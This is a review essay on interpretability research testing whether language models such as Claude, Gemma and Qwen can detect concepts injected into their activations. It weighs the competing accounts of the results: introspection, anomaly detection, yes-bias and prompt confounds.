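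A yes-bias can't produce these scores, and noise would only lower them. Information about the injection clearly reaches the answer, but it is less clear that the model is monitoring itself, because changing the activations on a sentence may simply change what the sentence appears to mean. Godet's vectors came from pairs such as "dog" and "animal", and a reader of *Introspection via localization* suspected that they made a sentence seem more abstract. When asked which sentence was the most abstract, Qwen2.5-14B picked the injected one 90.0% of the time, slightly more often than when asked about injected thoughts (89.2%). When asked for the most concrete sentence, it picked the injected one only 1.0% of the time, far below chance. A reply took this as a sign of introspection, because an injected thought might well seem abstract to the model. But a model that was just reading a distorted sentence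 would give the same answers.

Another reader altered the text of one sentence, injected nothing, and asked the same Qwen model to find the injected thought. The model chose the altered sentence every time when it had typos and 92% of the time when it was in capital letters. When one sentence had typos and another had a real injection, the model chose the sentence with typos 94% of the time and the one with the injection 6%, and warning it about a decoy hardly helped. When the decoy was a sentence in French, it chose the injection 60% of the time and the French 37%. So the model can find an injection when nothing else stands out, but it doesn't reliably distinguish a change in its activations from unusual text.

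### How a model gets from "no" to "yes"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Uzay Macar, Li Yang and colleagues, gives the most detailed answer to the yes-bias objection. Lindsey is also an author, as one of the project's two advisers, so this is partly his own reply. The researchers worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, using 500 concepts. They found moderate detection rates and no false positives with Lindsey's prompt and several variants. A prompt that didn't mention injection, and one that described injected thoughts as strong associations, produced more false positives and fewer detections.

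As with Claude, the ability appeared only during post-training. Before post-training, Gemma reported an injected thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection and about as often in trials with one. Macar and colleagues then followed another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, through its published training stages. After training on example answers, OLMo gave many false positives and could not tell the two kinds of trial apart. The ability emerged at the next stage, direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. When the researchers repeated this stage with the preferences shuffled, almost all of the benefit disappeared.

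The researchers tested whether detection depended on a single "yes" direction in the activations. They took pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected and injected the first vector minus the second, and then the second minus the first. These injections point in opposite directions, so if one direction controlled the answer, at most one of them could trigger detection. Both did in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs.

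They then looked for features (recurring patterns of activity inside the model) that affect the answer. Some, which they call gates, are most active when there is no injection and push the model towards "no". Hundreds of thousands of others, which they call evidence carriers, sit in earlier layers. Each evidence carrier responds to injections in a particular direction, and together they suppress the gates. Some evidence carriers are specific to a topic, such as geological terms when the concept is granite, and others respond to things like interjections.

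When the researchers reset the leading gates in injected trials to their normal levels, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the suppressed levels into clean trials made Gemma claim an injection in up to 25.1% of them. Removing the features that most strongly promote "yes" made no meaningful difference. Gemma reports an injection mainly because the gates stop holding back "yes", and a simple bias toward "yes" doesn't explain this well.

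The explanation that injection acts as noise is harder to dismiss. Many of the gates are also active around negative answers to other questions, so this circuit looks rather like the habit of saying no that Shiller describes, with injection disrupting it. Macar and colleagues have shown that the disruption passes through an organised mechanism that is sensitive to direction, which is more than general confusion. It matters a great deal how far the same gates also suppress "yes" on unrelated questions, and log-odds on those questions would measure this better than counts of answers. The detailed circuit also comes from Gemma, and Claude may work differently.

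*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* presents evidence that Gemma can detect more than its ordinary answers show. Weakening Gemma's tendency to refuse raised detection but also produced some false positives. Adding a single trained vector raised detection even more, with no false positives on concepts that the researchers had kept out of the training. But they trained the vector on correct answers to the injection question, so its success is better evidence that the information is available inside Gemma than that Gemma would use it without such help.

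## Is noticing that something is odd the same as introspection?

A model could correctly report an injection by registering that something is unusual, without representing any thought as a thought. The controls against a yes-bias don't rule this out, because an anomaly detector would respond in injected trials but not in clean ones, and wouldn't change the answers to unrelated questions, such as those about penguins. Lindsey proposes anomaly detection as a possible mechanism, so he and his critics disagree mainly about whether it amounts to introspection and whether the models do anything more.

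In Lindsey's trials with large random vectors, the model sometimes detected an injection even though there was no concept to identify, since a random vector doesn't stand for one. It reported an injected thought in nine out of 100 trials. In those nine, it was right that there had been an injection, but it had to make up any thought it named.

### Detecting something and guessing "apple"

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), philosopher Harvey Lederman and linguist Kyle Mahowald of the University of Texas at Austin tested whether a model can detect that something is odd without identifying what it is. They repeated Lindsey's experiment on two of the largest openly available models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using his 50 concepts and 771 others.

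Among coherent replies, Qwen's detection rate peaked at 53.9%, with injection at layer 30, but its rate of correct identification peaked at only 13.9%, at layer 70. Llama's best rates were 31.7% and 12.9%, both at layer 30. Neither model reported an injection in a clean trial, but Qwen had only 30 clean trials, so its true false-positive rate could be almost 10%.

Lederman and Mahowald call the mechanism content-agnostic. They think the models detect that something has happened without knowing what, and name the right concept only when the injection pushes them to talk about it. Part of their evidence is the models' wrong answers. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong answers, 3,542 (74.8%) were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. "Apple" seems to be a default for Qwen, which gives it a 97% probability in reply to "Name a word" with no injection. Qwen's other wrong answers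 were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. A model with partial access to the content should produce near misses, such as "ship" for "oceans", but these answers look more like guesses made without any access.

One weakness in the argument is that the grader, Claude 3 Haiku, had instructions to accept any answer in the same "semantic neighborhood" as correct, which removed near misses from the wrong answers before anyone analysed them. But Qwen never scored above 13.9% even with this lenient grading, so near misses can't have been common.

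The other experiments don't depend on wrong guesses. In one, the researchers replaced the model's opening "Ok." with the concept itself, such as "Bread." This raised the rate at which Qwen named the concept by up to 17.7 percentage points and the rate at which it detected the injection by up to 11.4. Neither model reported an injection when the odd word appeared without one, so the models weren't just reacting to their own strange text.

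In another experiment, the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the question. Qwen still detected injections nearly as often, but it mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was at layer 50 or later. If Qwen had already identified the concept when it detected the injection, stopping should have made little difference. For injections at layers 20 to 40, which include the layers where Lederman and Mahowald trust the detections most, stopping made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept. But Qwen may have mentioned it too rarely at those layers for a drop to show.

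The timing of the answers also supports this. Qwen usually said "apple" or another wrong word about 12 words into its reply. Correct answers came later, after about 15 words with injection at layer 20 and 43 words at layer 35. The model seems to give a default answer unless the injection has time to override it.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues say their results rule out generic noise, because after the injection stopped, their Qwen model still had some information about which concept it had received. Lederman and Mahowald accept that the information persists but doubt that the model recognises it. A leftover trace of the concept "bread" could make the model more likely to pick "bread" from a list even if it hasn't noticed anything. Both can be right, since ruling out noise doesn't show that the model recognises the information.

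### Hands, cows and another model's mind

Lederman and Mahowald also kept the wording of Lindsey's set-up but asked questions whose correct answer was plainly no. At layer 30 and the highest strength, Qwen answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it could feel hands. It answered yes 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. The detection question got more yeses than either, so they conclude that there is a real effect on top of the bias toward answering yes. Still, 29% is high enough that perhaps half of the detections at that layer did not come from noticing the injection.

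The result for hands may not be entirely due to bias, however. The researchers had told the model that they would switch on the feeling of hands in half of the trials. A model that detected some change, without knowing what it was, might accept the only explanation it had been given. This can't explain the result for the cow, which has nothing to do with the model's own state.

Lederman and Mahowald also showed Qwen a transcript of Lindsey's test and asked whether the *other* model in it had received an injection. Nothing in the transcript could reveal the answer. At many layers, an injected Qwen answered yes about the other model as often as about itself. At some early layers it answered yes much more often about itself, and in a previous version of the paper they took this gap as evidence of "direct access" to Qwen's own state.

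They have since lost confidence in that reading, because the gap depends heavily on the wording of the prompts. The prompt about the other model was much longer than the original. When they asked about Qwen itself in a similarly long prompt, yes answers at early layers dropped there too. They then wrote a short prompt about another model, and the rate of yes answers rose, although it often stayed significantly below the rate for Qwen itself.

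Despite all this, Lederman and Mahowald tentatively conclude that open models can introspect. They compare the models to the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 description of people. On this comparison, the models really do detect that something is unusual, but they make up an account of what it is.

### Prompts that pass for injections

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) ask what the detection itself consists of. They set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. One is privileged access, meaning that a report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone can't explain. Some other studies fail this condition. Models in those studies predict labels that researchers computed from the models' own activations, but the three found that simple classifiers could predict the labels from the input. Lindsey's test meets the condition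 by design, because an injection leaves the text unchanged.

Singh and colleagues object that in Lindsey's trials, "my activations were altered" and "something is unusual" are always true together. To separate them, they added trials with no injection but with a prompt designed to make the model obsessed with a concept. A typical prompt is "The answer to everything is sushi." They call this the gaslight condition.

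When the models could answer only "injection" or "no injection", Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B separated injected trials from clean ones well, but they also labelled gaslight trials as injections. Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought in 10.9% of real injections and 48.5% of gaslight trials. These mistakes are partly excusable, because a model that has just read 20 lines telling it to think only of sushi, and cannot answer that the prompt is the cause, may reasonably report an injected thought.

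So the researchers added a third option, prompt manipulation. With their main wording, Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen-3-32B strongly preferred "nothing". Llama gave more varied answers when they set out the task as a conversation:

| What the researchers did | Model answers "nothing" | Model answers "injection" | Model answers "prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
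| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Wrote an obsessive prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Singh and colleagues count this as a failure because Llama attributed real injections to the prompt almost as often as it identified them correctly. When Llama reported any interference, it was slightly more likely to choose "injection" after an injection (52%) than after an obsessive prompt (38%). But results varied a lot between concepts, and such answers are too unreliable to show where a thought came from.

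I'd expect the choice of layer to matter here, but the available numbers can't show how much.

The researchers injected Llama at layer 2 of 80, where its detection was most accurate, using vectors recorded at the concept word itself. Adding such a vector that early in the network is close to inserting the word into the question, so a model could easily mistake one for the other. Lindsey's best results came from injections about two-thirds of the way through the layers. The model might more easily distinguish a deeper injection from text, even if it detected the injection less often.

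Singh and colleagues couldn't run their test on Claude because nobody outside Anthropic has access to its activations. *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) has the same limitation. Shiller repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. He calls the results "fairly messy" and thinks other factors generally undermine the case for introspection. In his view, it is now up to researchers with special access to show that their models are different.

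### A monitor or a tripwire

Singh and colleagues' other condition is second-order computation, which means the report must come from a state that represents something about another state, such as "my answer was a guess". Using activations isn't enough, because everything a language model does uses them. A model that judges whether a review is positive reads its own internal state in some sense, but that isn't usually called introspection. Singh and colleagues compare this to the difference between an ordinary program, which uses the values in its memory, and a reflective program, which can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

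Lindsey's fourth condition, metacognitive representation, requires much the same thing. His indirect evidence that the model meets it is that answering "yes" seems to need an extra internal step. Singh and colleagues show why that step may not be enough by imagining a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule includes the extra step and could be very reliable, but it doesn't represent a thought about anything.

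Lindsey's data do count against this particular rule. Adding a vector *v* at strength *α* to activations *h* changes their squared size by

Δ = *α*²‖*v*‖² + 2*α*(*h* · *v*)

Here ‖*v*‖ is the length of the vector, and *h* · *v* is positive if the vector points roughly the same way as the activations. For a random vector, *h* · *v* is close to zero. Concept vectors at strength 2 worked better than random vectors as large as a concept vector at strength 8. If only size mattered, 4‖*v*‖² + 4(*h* · *v*) would have to exceed 64‖*v*‖², so *h* · *v* would have to be more than 15‖*v*‖². But then subtracting the concept vector at strength 4 would shrink the activations and would not trigger the rule. Subtraction at that strength actually worked about as well as an ordinary injection.

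Claude's mechanism must therefore respond to more than size, and Macar and colleagues found that the one in Gemma responds to direction. A large collection of tripwires, each set off by a different direction, would fit these results, but it might not represent any thought.

Singh and colleagues suggest what would be better evidence that a model has a state representing "my processing is abnormal." The state should respond to different kinds of abnormality, and the model should also use it for other purposes, such as hedging an answer. Researchers should be able to separate the state from its usual trigger, for instance by making the activations large without an injection.

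They admit that their own gaslight test can't settle this question. A real monitor might represent a thought without representing its source, just as a person can have a tune in their head without knowing whether they heard it in a shop. A model could also learn to recognise some mark that injections leave, and pass the test without monitoring anything. The test shows that these open models don't reliably track injections as such, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they represent their own thoughts.

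Lindsey's prefill experiment is harder to explain by a general sense of oddness, because the result depended on whether the injected concept matched the prefilled word. A detector that ignored content would treat matching and unrelated concepts alike. Neither critical paper addresses this result. The result could still come from a simple check of whether a word fits earlier activations, without the model thinking about its own thoughts.

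In his interview with VentureBeat, Lindsey went further than anomaly detection would justify. Besides the "one step of meta", he said of the model, "It knows that this is what it's thinking about." Lederman and Mahowald's results suggest that this isn't true of the open models. Later in the interview, though, he said he knew of "some boring linear algebra mechanism" that could produce each result. His critics say something similar, but he doesn't think a boring mechanism disqualifies the ability from being introspection. His paper claims only a functional ability, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. They object to the stronger reading that a term like "introspective awareness" encourages.

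### What to call it

The forum commenter who compared the experiment to a tap on the shoulder proposed the name "injected signal detection" instead of "introspection". The commenter also complained that Lindsey assumes an introspective mechanism exists when he classifies the ways introspection fails. The commenter was wrong to say that Lindsey's definition leaves out any "meta" process. But the narrower name avoids the assumption that models able to detect injections can also access their natural activations. vgel, Vaněk and colleagues make that assumption in *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, writing that "it stands to reason". The name fits the main experiment well but not the prefill experiment, where Claude judges whether it meant to say something.

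Another forum writer defended the word "introspection", which for many people just means accessing and reporting one's current internal state. The writer thought Lindsey's experiments clearly had the three features that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as necessary: introspection concerns mental states, they are one's own, and they are current or very recent. The timing is hard to dispute. But whether a bread vector is a mental state is a philosophical question that injection experiments can't settle, and a Qwen model that answers yes just as readily when asked about another model's mind isn't clearly reporting on its own.

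That last problem resembles an objection the philosopher Daria Zakharova raises in *Missing the Subject*, which doesn't discuss Lindsey. She criticises a "lightweight" account on which a system introspects if it represents its own mental states in a way that can guide its behaviour. She argues that people can be wrong about whether they are hungry or angry, but when they introspect they can't be wrong about whose hunger or anger it is. Her example of a model without this immunity guesses a randomness setting by examining its own earlier text, which anyone else could examine too. Lindsey's requirement of internality excludes such cases. But the Qwen results look like an instance of the error she describes, because the model registers that someone has had an injection but is wrong about who.

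Zakharova also argues that language models lack a persistent subject to do the introspecting, since little besides the text of a conversation connects one step to the next. She allows that some people would accept a subject that lasts only a moment, which is all Lindsey's test requires. Her remaining argument is more relevant to the test. She says that a smart heating system monitors and adjusts the temperature in every room and sends reports to the owner's phone, and that calling this introspection would make the word trivial. Lindsey's definition requires more than this kind of monitoring, but if Claude has only a set of tripwires, such monitoring would be enough to explain his evidence.

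Robert Long's essay *Can AI systems introspect?* takes a middle position. Long admires Lindsey's paper and finds the abilities impressive, but says it is hard to know what introspection would mean for an AI system. He thinks arguably none of the abilities Lindsey tested is quite like the central human cases, such as noticing that one is hungry or unsure.

Press coverage dropped such distinctions. IBM wrote in a headline that models are beginning to "notice their own thoughts", while Gülen wrote in another that they can't reliably explain "their own thoughts". Both headlines assume that the models have thoughts of their own to report, but in the main experiment Lindsey had inserted the thoughts. VentureBeat omitted the word "functional" and wrote that models already have "genuine introspective awareness", at least in rudimentary form. A year later, Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether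 AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) more carefully said that Lindsey's result "looked a lot like introspection" and that introspection is hard to define precisely.

Whether to call this introspection matters most for the question of consciousness. An Anthropic employee who hadn't worked on the study wrote on a forum that it was a substantial reason to think recent models have some subjective experience, though the employee still worried about "boring" explanations. Another user replied that models could plausibly introspect in this way without any experience. Lederman and Mahowald point out that on the higher-order thought theory of consciousness, introspective access may be enough for conscious experience, though they don't say whether their findings are of the right kind. A bare signal that something is odd doesn't seem to be enough, because the theory requires a thought about one's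 own mental state. The July 2026 study of what Claude can put into words made it even easier to jump to conclusions about consciousness, because it borrowed the name "global workspace" from a theory of consciousness.
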